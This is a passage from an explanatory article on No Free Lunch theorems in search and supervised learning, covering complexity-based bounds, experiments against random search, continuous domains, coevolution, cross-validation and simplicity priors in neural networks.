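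On this measure, every computable algorithm needs on average at least some constant times |X| evaluations, so none can improve on random search by more than a constant factor as the space grows. Each algorithm's worst function has a short description, because a program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and print one on which the algorithm finds the maximum last. That program is only slightly longer than the algorithm, however large the space, so the worst function keeps a fixed share of the probability.

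Everitt and colleagues point out that the constant may be tiny. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, it is on the order of 2^−100, so the bound has no practical effect in a space of a million points. They extend the linear bound to algorithms that no computer could run, using the functions with a single good point. Suppose, for illustration, that these functions were equally likely and had a total probability of 1%. On 30-bit strings, they would add more than five million evaluations to any algorithm's average, even if the algorithm solved every other problem immediately.

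Such an average can therefore be large because the algorithm does extremely badly on a few problems, even if it does well on most. The bound is also uninformative for measures whose worst score stays fixed as the space grows, such as the best value found in m evaluations when the set of values does not change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not capture how hard a function is to optimise. They contrast this with prediction, where preferring simple explanations is in a sense optimal.

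### A simple hard function for every heuristic

The almost-no-free-lunch theorem shows that such hard cases lie close to any function on which a search succeeds. Droste, Jansen and Wegener, in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2002), prove it for functions on strings of n bits. Jansen (2012) gives the exact numbers in the lecture slides *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*. Take any heuristic and any function f with values from 0 to N − 1. There are at least

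N^(2^(n/3) − 1)

altered functions on which the heuristic fails to find the maximum within 2^(n/3) evaluations, with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n/3). As Igel adds, each of them agrees with f on all but at most 2^(n/3) strings.

With 30 bits, the proof groups the strings by their first 20 bits into 1,048,576 blocks of 1,024 strings each. In 1,024 evaluations on f, the heuristic can enter at most 1,024 blocks, so there is a block that it enters with a probability of at most 1,024/1,048,576, or 1/1,024. The proof then changes f on this block by raising the value of one string to N, above every value of f, and giving the other 1,023 strings any values from 0 to N − 1. Until the heuristic enters the block, it receives the same values as it would on f, so it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the new maximum within 1,024 evaluations.

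Many of the altered functions are almost as simple as f. Each can be described by the program for f plus an exception for a single string, which adds about n bits. A set of functions with a limit on complexity will usually include such functions, unless f is already very close to the limit.

The heuristic still finds the good values of f on the altered function and misses only the one hidden string. The theorem therefore matters most to people who need the exact maximum and have reason to think it might be isolated. Droste and colleagues conclude that heuristics can succeed only on functions "giving the right hints".

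García-Martínez, Rodriguez and Lozano (2012) report in *Arbitrary function optimisation with metaheuristics* that Droste and colleagues also describe a simple, non-artificial problem that simulated annealing would hardly solve. García-Martínez and colleagues reply that a heuristic can fail on a few such problems and still be useful on real-world problems in general, which may form a much smaller set than all functions of limited complexity.

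### Tests against random search

García-Martínez and colleagues tested this view on ten classes of problems from the research literature, all with strings of bits as solutions. The classes included OneMax, satisfiability and splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. For each run they drew a random instance, usually with 20 to several hundred bits, and gave each of five algorithms a million evaluations. They then ranked the algorithms from 1 to 5 by the best value found and averaged the ranks over 1,000 instances.

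| Algorithm | How it searches | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tabu search | Explores neighbours and avoids undoing recent changes | 2.05 |
| Simulated annealing | Accepts worse neighbours less and less often | 2.55 |
| Repeated local search | Climbs to a local optimum, then restarts at random | 2.76 |
| CHC | Evolves a population of 50 strings | 2.87 |
| Random search | Draws strings at random | 4.77 |

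The ranks barely changed when García-Martínez and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with new instances, but they depended on the evaluation budget. In the first few evaluations, drawing random strings was better than exploring the neighbourhood of one random string. The heuristics overtook random sampling only later.

In a second experiment, García-Martínez and colleagues put a random permutation between each algorithm and the problem, so that every string received the value of some other string and neighbours no longer tended to have similar values. They used smaller instances of 20 to 32 bits because the permutation needed a lot of memory. Versions of the five algorithms that never revisited a point now performed equally well throughout the run. The unmodified versions of simulated annealing and CHC fell behind, probably because they revisited points more often. Since the problems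 were of the same kind as in the first experiment before their values were permuted, the heuristics' earlier lead must have come from how the values were arranged, not from how many good values there were.

The evidence for the claim about real-world problems is less direct. García-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the ten classes represented the binary problems people care about, and ran the non-revisiting algorithms on small, unpermuted instances of these classes, not on problems from industry. For all algorithms to tie over the problems of interest, the results would have to be reversed on other classes, where random search would start badly and finish among the best. None of the ten classes showed this pattern, although one consisted of "deceptive" functions, which researchers design to lead hill climbers away from the best point.

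They then used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability that a new class would show the reversal. After N trials with c successes, the rule gives the next trial a success probability of (c + 1)/(N + 2). With no reversals in ten classes, this is 1/12, or about 8%. They reasoned that it would take ten reversed classes to balance the ten they had tested, and calculated the probability of that as (1/12)^10, about 1.6 × 10^-11.

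This calculation misapplies the rule. Finding one reversed class would raise the probability that the next is reversed to 2/13, and so on. The product

1/12 × 2/13 × … × 10/21

is 1/352,716, or about three in a million. Even this figure assumes that the ten classes are like random draws from the problems of interest, but researchers chose them for study, sometimes because they illustrate how a particular algorithm works. The experiment is good evidence that common heuristics beat random search on the kinds of problem in the literature, and much weaker evidence about everything else.

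Wallace later used the travelling salesman problem to test the explanation behind such results, that neighbours have similar values. For 20 random maps of ten cities, Wallace listed every round trip and all its neighbours, which differ from it in two legs. The shortest trip over all the maps had length 66, and the most common length was 105. A neighbour of a trip of length 85 was on average about four times as likely as a random trip to have any given nearby length. For trips of length 67, a neighbour was more than 23,000 times as likely. Samples of two million trips on maps of 100 cities also largely fitted the conditions. All the maps had random distances, so the test does not cover actual road networks, where distances follow geography.

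## Search settings that the theorem's premises leave out

Algorithms that tie under the theorem can perform differently if the class of functions is restricted or the kind of search changes. The theorem assumes finitely many points and values, no repeated evaluations, a score computed from a single trace, and no information about the function except its values. Many real searches violate at least one of these assumptions. Some violations give an algorithm a real advantage even when performance is averaged uniformly over all functions, while others matter very little.

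### Continuous domains

A continuous search space, such as the settings of an oven dial, has infinitely many points, so we can't average over functions by counting them. In *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, Auger and Teytaud (2010) instead treat the unknown function as random and look for probability distributions under which all algorithms tie. They conclude that the No Free Lunch theorem does not hold on continuous domains. On countably infinite domains, such as the whole numbers, they find a weaker form of the theorem, in which all algorithms tie under some non-trivial distributions.

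In *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) accept the result for continuous domains but find a gap in its proof. They also show which assumption is responsible for the result. Of the random functions they consider on the interval from 0 to 1, two kinds do make all algorithms tie. In one, the value at each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, as with Culberson's adversary. In the other, the function has the same random value everywhere, so it makes no difference where an algorithm searches.

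Alabert and colleagues then require the random function to be measurable. Roughly, this means that the set of points where the function exceeds a given level has a definite length, so we can average the function over an interval. Independent values fail this requirement because any interval contains infinitely many of them, so their average would not be random. A function whose average over every interval is fixed in advance is itself fixed at almost every point.

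The general proof uses correlations. If all algorithms tie after two evaluations, every pair of points must have the same correlation, however close together or far apart they are. Measurability forces the correlation to approach 1 as two points move together. It must therefore be 1 for every pair, which leaves only the constant random functions. (The proof assumes that the values have a finite variance. It also assumes a tie on every performance measure, so other random functions might still produce a tie on the best value alone.)

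Rowe and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They leave out probability and treat the theorem as a symmetry between sets of functions and sets of traces. They find that algorithms tie exactly when the set of functions is closed under permutation, on infinite domains as well as finite ones. On infinite domains, they also require each algorithm to cover the whole space in as few steps as its size allows. A search of the positive integers that tries all the odd numbers first fails this requirement, because it takes infinitely many steps to reach 2. They show that closure is enough for a tie without this requirement if the performance measure uses only a finite number of evaluations, as every practical measure does.

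Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, explains how both results can be true. If a measurable function is above some level on one part of the interval and at or below it on another, and both parts have positive length, a permutation can scatter the high values over a set of points so irregular that it has no definite length. The rearranged function is not measurable, so a set of measurable functions can be closed under permutation only if all its members are constant almost everywhere. Vose calls measurability an artificial constraint, but Alabert and colleagues consider it natural because people who search a continuous domain care about order and distance as well as the number of points.

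The two sides also mean different things by a tie. In an example from Alabert and colleagues, a fair coin flip sets the value at each point to 0 or 1, except at one special point, where 0 has a probability of 2/3. Every function with values 0 and 1 is possible, and the set of these functions is closed, so the theorem of Rowe and colleagues applies. But an algorithm that starts at the special point is more likely to get 0 as its first value than one that starts elsewhere.

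Counting functions gives frequencies only on a finite domain. On an infinite domain, there are as many functions with a 1 at the first point as functions with a 1 at each of the first ten points, so the symmetry doesn't determine average performance without a probability distribution over the functions.

*From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, still gives continuous optimisation as a clear case where the theorem does not apply. That is correct for measurable random functions, but it does not explain why optimisers work on a computer, where the search space is always a finite grid and the original theorem holds. Alabert and colleagues reply that software can now work in arbitrary precision, but any one computer's memory still limits it to finitely many numbers. Algorithms perform differently on the functions people optimise on this grid because neighbouring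 points usually have similar values.

For continuous domains, Auger and Teytaud also derive an optimal algorithm for a given distribution of functions and number of evaluations. They work backwards, finding the best final evaluation for every possible record, then the best one before it, and so on. There are usually far too many records to do this exactly, so they approximate the answer by simulating possible continuations of the search.

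### Repeated evaluations

Suppose the baker keeps no notebook and picks one of the four settings at random each day. If one setting is best, finding it takes four bakes on average, compared with 2.5 for random search without repeats. With N points the averages are N and (N + 1)/2, so forgetting nearly doubles the search time in a large space. The loss is the same wherever the best point lies, so it isn't offset by a gain on any other function in the base class. Marshall and Hinton point out that two kinds of random search can therefore perform differently, even though neither uses the scores.

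Marshall and Hinton prove that, for any problem distribution and any measure that never falls when a search sees additional values, a randomly chosen order of distinct points does on average at least as well as a randomly chosen algorithm that repeats points. They summarise this as showing that random enumeration has the best expected performance of all search algorithms. That is too strong, because a particular algorithm that repeats points can do better. On OneMax with ten bits, a climber that flips a random bit at each step and undoes the flip if the value falls will often revisit points, but it needs only about 23 evaluations on average to find the optimum, repeats included, against 512.5 for random enumeration.

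We can't infer that an algorithm which beats enumeration on one set of problems should do worse than enumeration on any other set whose relation to the first is unknown, unless we treat its behaviour on the second set as a random draw from all possible behaviours. But an algorithm such as hill climbing follows the same rule on both sets.

Remembering visited points removes the loss. If the baker writes down each setting and skips those already tried, the forgetful method becomes ordinary random search. Tabu search keeps a memory of this kind, and Sroka notes that some evolutionary algorithms discard duplicates. An algorithm that goes through the space in a fixed order needs only a counter. For an adaptive algorithm, checking each new candidate against the record is worthwhile when evaluations take a lot of time or money.

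The encoding can also introduce repeats. In the earlier example, 1,000 solutions had two encodings each and ten solutions were best, and Igel and Toussaint's formula gave an average of about 95 evaluations. Marshall and Hinton object that algorithms no longer tie when solutions have more than one encoding. The average of 95 is correct for a random order of the 2,000 encodings, but an algorithm that tries one encoding of every solution before the second encoding of any needs 91 evaluations on average, and one that always tries both encodings in succession needs 181. The algorithms differ because the set of functions that give both encodings of a solution the same value is not closed under permutation of the encodings.

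Evaluating the same option again is sometimes useful. If the family's scores vary from day to day, the baker learns something new from a second loaf at 200 °C. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and will want to play a good one again. Wolpert and Macready point out in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that the theorem need not apply when such repeats are allowed.

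The function may also change between evaluations. Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that algorithms still perform equally well after the first evaluation when their performance is averaged over all the one-to-one ways functions could change into one another. But one algorithm may outperform another under a particular kind of change. For example, if the oven's thermostat slips by one setting every day, a baker who turns the dial by one setting to match gets the same loaf every time.

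### Comparing two algorithms on the same function

The theorem covers performance measures that score one algorithm's trace at a time. If we instead score the traces of two algorithms on the same function together, the score can still show a difference between them after averaging over all functions.

Wolpert and Macready prove this with an example that can be pictured as an oven with three settings, 180, 200 and 220 °C, where each loaf scores 1, 2 or 3. Bakers C and D each bake two loaves. C starts at 180, then goes to 200 after a 1 or a 2 and to 220 after a 3. D starts at 200, then goes to 180 after a 1 and to 220 after a 2. D's move after a 3 doesn't matter. If the three settings score 1, 2 and 3 in that order, C gets a 1 and a 2, while D gets a 2 and a 3.

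C and D don't swap results on any function. When C gets a 2 and a 3, D never gets a 1 and a 2. If C found the 2 first, the 3 is at 200, where D starts, so D has a 3. If C found the 3 first, 180 scores 3 and 220 scores 2. D then either starts with a 1 and finds the 3 at 180, or starts with a 2 and finds another 2 at 220.

If a 2 and a 3 now score two points, a 1 and a 2 score none, and any other pair scores one, D beats C by two points on one function, and C never beats D by more than one. Their averages over all 27 functions are equal, so C must win by one point on two more functions than D. Wolpert and Macready show that such asymmetries disappear when the two algorithms visit no points in common, as with two hill climbers that start far apart and stop early. In 1997 they did not know how common or how large the asymmetries were in general.

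Comparisons of this kind are routine when a problem has several objectives. The baker might want bread that tastes good and uses little electricity, so each setting has a pair of values. The theorem still applies, because Y can be any finite set, including a set of pairs. Corne and Knowles (2003), in *No Free Lunch and Free Leftovers Theorems for Multiobjective Optimisation Problems*, confirm this and also show that all algorithms tie over the set of all problems with a given Pareto front. The front is the set of best available trade-offs, where one objective can improve only if another gets worse. Reassigning the pairs among the settings leaves the front unchanged, so the set of problems is closed under permutation. Specifying only the shape of the front when designing test problems therefore doesn't favour any algorithm.

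Researchers often compare two sets of trade-offs directly instead of scoring each set separately. Corne and Knowles prove a "Free Leftovers" theorem for this case. They show that, over all problems whose values are permutations of one another, every algorithm outperforms at least one other algorithm on a certain comparative measure.

A single objective is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one of the three settings is best, with equal chances, and three bakers try them in these orders:

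- 180, 200, 220
- 200, 220, 180
- 220, 180, 200

All three bakers need two bakes on average. But the baker who starts at 200 finds the best setting sooner than the one who starts at 180 in two cases out of three, when the best setting is 200 or 220. Similarly, starting at 220 usually beats starting at 200, and starting at 180 usually beats starting at 220. Each order usually beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so usually beating one rival does not make an algorithm better overall.

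### Self-play

In self-play, a program trains by playing games against itself or a partner, then plays a real match against an opponent. Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that some training methods are better than others even when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. The program's final score depends on the opponent's replies in the match, which the training games may not have included.

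In their small example, the program has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations gives the program a payoff of 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible payoff tables. Suppose the program has learned in training that, against reply 2, move 1 yields 1/2 and move 2 yields 1. In the match, the opponent knows the table and picks the reply that is worse for the program.

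With move 1, the program can get only 1/2, because the opponent can choose reply 2. With move 2, the result depends on reply 1, whose payoff the program has not seen. That payoff is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so the expected result is 3/4, which is 1/4 more than with move 1. The gap is also 1/4 if the opponent knows only a quarter of the table, in which case the two moves are worth 5/8 and 7/8.

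Averaged over all 16 tables, a program that sees reply 2 to each move and picks the move with the higher payoff gets 11/16. One that picks the move with the lower payoff gets 9/16, and one that ignores its training gets 10/16. Wolpert and Macready sometimes describe the better method as at least as good on every table, but their proof covers only the average. The description is true in this example, but with three possible payoffs the better method can lose on some tables, because a move that did well in training may do very badly against an unseen reply.

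This first free lunch comes from the final choice, not the search. Even in ordinary optimisation, a baker who serves the worst loaf found so far does worse than one who serves the best. Wolpert and Macready's second example is more informative because both programs choose their final move the same way and differ only in how they train.

Suppose a game has ten moves with ten replies each, payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and time for ten training games. One program tests all ten replies to a single move, so it knows exactly what that move guarantees and can switch to an untested move if the guarantee is poor. Another program tests one reply to each move. The formulas give average payoffs of about 0.123 for the first program, 0.100 for the second, and 0.091 for a program with no training. As the numbers of moves and replies grow together, the first program's advantage over no training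 approaches 37%, while the second program's approaches zero.

The training traces still obey the original theorem. Only the final score depends on payoffs outside the trace. Wolpert and Macready find that the theorem also holds for typical coevolution in biology, as long as the same state never recurs, because nobody picks a champion for a later match. This supports Häggström's view that the coevolution of species is not a good objection to Dembski's use of the theorem. Service and Tauritz later studied free lunches in coevolution with several objectives in *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution* (2009).

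### Information beyond values

Many optimisation methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the function rises or falls in each direction. Suppose a sensor in the baker's four-setting oven also reports how much the score would change at the next hotter setting. Baking at 180 then reveals the score at 200 as well. If neither is the best, the baker goes to 220, which also reveals the score at 240. Baking at the single best setting takes one bake if that setting is 180, two if it is 200 or 220, and three if it is 240. The average over all rearrangements of the scores is two bakes, compared with 2.5 without the sensor.

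The advantage depends on getting the extra information with little extra work. If the baker had to bake a loaf at the next setting to measure the change, that loaf would count as an evaluation and the advantage would disappear. For a function of a thousand variables, estimating a gradient from values alone takes about a thousand extra evaluations. Software with access to the function's code can often compute the whole gradient with a few times the computation needed for one value, which is a large part of why gradients are so useful in high dimensions.

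Branch and bound also uses information that a black box doesn't provide, because it works with the lengths of single legs. In a delivery round with nine stops after the depot, a first leg that is too long rules out 40,320 of the 362,880 possible orders at once. The method could not start on an arbitrary table of route lengths, which has no legs to add up, so the theorem doesn't compare it with random search.

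A solver may also be able to read the problem's definition. Someone who sees the formula (x − 3)² can find its minimum without evaluating it anywhere. In a satisfiability problem, a condition that mentions only one variable fixes that variable, which halves the number of candidates. A person or a language model that writes an algorithm after reading the problem description can use such information too. This information does not always make the problem easy. The written conditions of a satisfiability problem determine all its solutions, but finding one can still take a very long time.

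## The version for learning from data

A search algorithm chooses which points to evaluate, whereas a supervised learning algorithm usually gets a fixed training set, a list of inputs with their correct labels, and has to predict the labels of other inputs. The target function, the unknown rule that gives each input its label, takes the place of the objective function. The learner tries to estimate the whole function, not just find its best point.

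Wolpert worked on learning before he worked on search. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) dates an early version of his result to 1992 and the main statement to a 1996 paper on the lack of a priori distinctions between learning algorithms. If all target functions are equally likely, every learner has the same expected error on inputs absent from the training set (off-training-set error). This error is the same as for random guessing, which is (|Y| − 1)/|Y| with |Y| possible labels, or 1/2 with two.

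### Eight kinds of loaf

Suppose the baker wants to predict whether a loaf will be good (1) or bad (0) from three yes-or-no facts: whether the flour is wholemeal, whether the dough rose overnight and whether the oven was hot. This gives eight kinds of loaf and 2^8 = 256 target functions. The baker has tried five kinds, and all five were good. Eight target functions agree with these results, one for each way of labelling the three untried kinds.

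The table shows how many of the three untried kinds each learner labels correctly. One learner predicts that all three will be good (111), another that all three will be bad (000), and the third that only the middle kind will be bad (101).

| True labels | Predicts 111 | Predicts 000 | Predicts 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
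| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other prediction also averages 1.5 correct labels. For each untried kind, four of the eight functions label it good and four label it bad, so either prediction is right for half of them. This is true whatever the first five results were, so, as with Culberson's adversary, those results give no information about the rest.

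The learners tie only on the kinds that are not in the training set. Over all eight kinds, a learner that remembers the training set gets 6.5 right on average, while one that guesses every time gets 4. Wolpert leaves out the inputs already seen so that learners get no credit for remembering them, much as the search theorem excludes repeated evaluations.

Wolpert's version also covers noisy labels, where two loaves of the same kind can turn out differently. Each kind then has its own probability of being good, and the theorem averages over all values of that probability from 0 to 1. The expected error on an untried kind is still 1/2, no matter how often each kind comes up.

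The tie depends on how we count errors. If throwing away a good loaf costs the baker 1 and selling a bad one costs 10, then on the uniform average, predicting "bad" costs 0.5 per loaf and predicting "good" costs 5, so a learner that always predicts "bad" wins. Squared error also breaks the tie. If the possible scores are 1, 2 and 3, always predicting 2 gives an average squared error of 2/3, and always predicting 1 gives 5/3. The theorem holds if every prediction has the same collection of possible losses, as it does when all mistakes count equally. The winners in these examples do not learn anything, since they ignore the training set and always make the safest prediction.

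For other distributions, Wolpert gives an inner-product formula like the one for search. A learner's expected error depends on how well its predictions match P(f | d), the probability of each target function f given the training set d.

### Choosing the model that did worst

People often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hold out part of the training data, train each candidate on the rest, and pick the candidate that predicts the held-out part best. The full procedure repeats this with different parts held out. Anti-cross-validation picks the candidate that predicts the held-out part worst.

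Wolpert imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of candidates, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Since the list is fixed, each scientist is in effect a single learner that turns a training set into predictions. The theorem applies to both, so they have the same off-training-set error on the uniform average. Suppose the baker's candidates are "every loaf is good" and "every loaf is bad". Whichever of the five good loaves the baker holds out, cross-validation picks the first candidate and anti-cross-validation picks the second. These are the first two learners in the table.

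Hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation. Wolpert infers that they must be relying on some P(f) that favours cross-validation, although nobody has managed to write it down. Scientists often argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or models with few parameters, but nobody disputes the assumption behind testing on held-out data.

### The textbook theorem

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, contains a different theorem with the same name. It applies to learners trained on at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a distribution of examples on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on it. This error is measured on inputs from the training set as well as unseen ones.

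We can prove this for the baker's eight kinds of loaf, assuming all kinds are equally common and the learner sees four loaves. At least four kinds remain unseen. Averaged over the 256 target functions, the learner mislabels half of the unseen kinds, which is at least two of the eight. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so its error is at least 1/4 on some function. A different learner that always predicts that function makes no errors on it.

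The proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad case exists. The theorem doesn't depend on how likely each function is, and it doesn't show how often a learner will meet a bad case.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls theorems like Wolpert's "measure-relative" and theorems like the textbook's "absolute". Under an absolute theorem, one learner can still be strictly better than another. Suppose the task is to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time, and a method succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Take any method and a sequence on which it fails. A second method can predict that sequence as long as the data match it, and follow the first method after any mismatch. The second method succeeds wherever the first does and on one more sequence. We can improve the second method in the same way, so no method is best.

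The textbook uses the theorem to help establish which classes of rules are learnable. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that, by the theorem, a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If there is no largest number, then for any amount of training data we can find twice as many inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and the baker's argument applies to them.

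### Guarantees from learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learners generalise, includes guarantees that hold for every distribution of examples. One of the simplest concerns empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a class F of rules the one with the fewest errors on the training set. Given n examples drawn independently from the same distribution, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

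√(ln |F| / (2n)).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. Picking the rule with the most training errors gets equally close to the worst rule in F.

Such guarantees seem to contradict a theorem under which all learners tie. Wolpert gives two reasons not to use them to prefer one learner over another. They usually count errors on all inputs, including those already seen. They also fix the target function and average over possible training sets, although a scientist knows the training set and not the target function. He argues that, however large the input space is, such a guarantee can't justify preferring one learner on inputs outside the training set without an assumption about P(f).

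Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the first point often makes little difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and a million examples, the two kinds of error differ on average by less than one in a million. They instead reconcile the results by pointing out that when all target functions are equally likely, F almost certainly contains no useful rule. For example, if F has 1,000 rules, even the best one almost certainly errs on more than 49.999% of the 2^40 possible inputs, and the worst on less than 50.001%, so getting close to the best rule is hardly better than getting close to the worst.

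Wolpert's second objection matters when a rule does surprisingly well. Suppose one of the 1,000 rules errs on only 40% of the 10,000 training examples. If every rule were really wrong half the time, the chance of such a result would be less than one in 10^83, so a learning theorist would conclude that the rule is better than guessing. Someone who believes in the uniform distribution would have considered the result just as unlikely beforehand, but after seeing it they would have to call it a coincidence and still expect the rule to be wrong on half of all new inputs.

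Wolpert thinks anyone who uses a particular learner must show that P(f) suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert must first justify assuming a uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They also question whether it makes sense to speak of an objective probability for each learning problem.

Their main argument is that Wolpert's theorem treats a learner as a function of the data alone, while many standard methods have a second input. Empirical risk minimisation needs a class of rules, and cross-validation needs a list of candidates. The user's assumptions go into this second input, and we can expect the method to do well only relative to the class it is given. This standard justifies minimising training errors but not maximising them.

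The argument also distinguishes cross-validation from anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does worst on the held-out data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple version of cross-validation that trains m candidates on the first half of n examples and compares them on the second half. Its expected error is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best candidate, while anti-cross-validation's is at most the same amount below that of the worst. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, this margin is about 2.1 percentage points. Cross-validation's expected error can therefore exceed anti-cross-validation's by at most 4.3 points on any distribution, but it is more than 80 points lower if one candidate errs 5% of the time and another 95%.

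The two methods still perform equally well outside the training set when averaged uniformly over target functions, because functions on which the candidates differ much are extremely rare. But Wolpert speculates that cross-validation might eventually be justified by a head-to-head distinction, in which one method sometimes wins by a large margin and never loses by as much. These bounds seem to provide such a distinction when the input space is so large that repeats hardly matter. They give anyone who wants to avoid a large loss a reason to prefer cross-validation, without any assumption about P(f).

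Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of F still has to be defended, which leads back to David Hume's question of why past regularities should continue. They also admit that the separation between method and class breaks down for deep neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the class excludes very little. The networks still generalise, apparently because the usual training procedure tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the data.

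### Occam's razor as a prior

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for simple functions is enough for learning in general. Like Häggström, they reject the uniform distribution because it makes past observations useless for prediction. They replace it with a prior in which a function's probability falls as its shortest description gets longer, much like the universal distribution for search.

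Lattimore and Hutter first prove that, for a fixed number of unseen inputs in a large enough space, some learner has an expected error below 1/2. If every training label is 1, this learner predicts 1 for the remaining inputs. The function that is 1 everywhere keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the space becomes. A function with a few exceptions among the unseen inputs needs a longer description to specify them, so its share shrinks towards zero. They call this result "unfortunately extremely weak" because the advantage over guessing may be tiny.

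Their second result is about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the target function has a description of K bits, there are n inputs, and the training set contains a small random fraction θ of them, the learner's error on the rest is at most roughly

2K/(θn).

If a function has a 1,000-bit description and a million inputs, and the learner sees 10% of those inputs, this is 2%. Constants in the proof might add another percentage point.

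The training set has to be varied. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the training set contains only the eight strings starting with 0, every label in it is 0. The simplest function that fits is 0 everywhere, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. Choosing the training examples at random makes this very unlikely.

No program can compute the shortest description of every function, so practical methods can only approximate this learner, using compression software. How simple a function is also depends on the programming language used to describe it. The choice of language makes little difference for large problems but could determine the result for one as small as the baker's eight kinds of loaf. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that preferring simplicity is still a bias, but they consider it universal because it favours no particular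 kind of structure.

### Compressible data and neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, ask whether real datasets and working neural networks actually have this bias in common. They start with a No Free Lunch theorem of their own. Suppose that n examples have random labels from C classes. The theorem concerns cross-entropy, a measure of error that is low when a classifier gives the correct labels high probability and equals ln C for uniform guessing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has a cross-entropy on these examples of at least

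ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K is the length of the classifier's description in bits and c is a constant. With two classes and a million examples, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description can improve on guessing by only about 1%. If a short classifier fits the labels well, they are almost certainly not random.

Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB with bzip2, a standard compression program. When they randomly shuffled the data, it compressed only to 837 MB, so much of the saving came from the order of the contents. This shows that the inputs have structure, but the learning theorem is about labels, so they also used trained networks to compress the labels, storing each network with the corrections needed to recover every label. This took fewer bits than listing the labels directly on most of the tabular datasets they tried,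 and also on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. Such networks detect local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, which makes little sense for data on clicks or airline delays. The networks still predicted well on new rows. The researchers could account for most of this performance with a bound that depends only on the training error, the number of examples and the compressed size of the network. For a network that compresses to 2,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, the bound puts the error on new data at most about 8 percentage points above the training error, with 99% confidence.

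They also tested language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for that sequence. One simple sequence is 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula (2 + i) × i. Larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias toward simple sequences.

The evidence from untrained networks is weaker. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100-bit strings with GPT-2, an older model, and measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to form it. Uniformly random strings averaged 98.36. Strings from GPT-2 networks with random weights averaged about 98.00, and those from trained networks between 46 and 61. With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference of 0.36 between random strings and untrained networks is very small but not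 due to chance. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training on text.

### Whether the theorem rules out general-purpose learners

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer could select a suitable learner for each new problem, contrary to the common inference from the theorem that a person must inspect the problem and choose. They regard the person and the available learners as together forming one learner, with selection as one of its steps. Suppose a program compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new examples from the same source is less than 3.4 percentage points above its held-out error. (Their formula gives 2.4.) Training so many models would be impractical, but the calculation shows that choosing from many models does not by itself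 lead to a bad selection.

They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger and more flexible one, either ViT or Swin. They averaged the two networks' outputs and penalised the larger one's weight in the average, so the combination relies on the small network unless the data favour the larger one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. ImageNet is much larger than the two CIFAR sets.

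| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Both combinations perform nearly as well as the better of their two networks in every column, except that the combination of GoogLeNet and ViT is about three points worse on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that one learner can handle both small and large datasets. However, all three datasets consist of photographs, so the experiment does not test whether one learner can handle different kinds of data.

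Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorem should play no part in deciding how far people can automate machine learning. Wolpert had already replied to Lattimore and Hutter that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about P(f).

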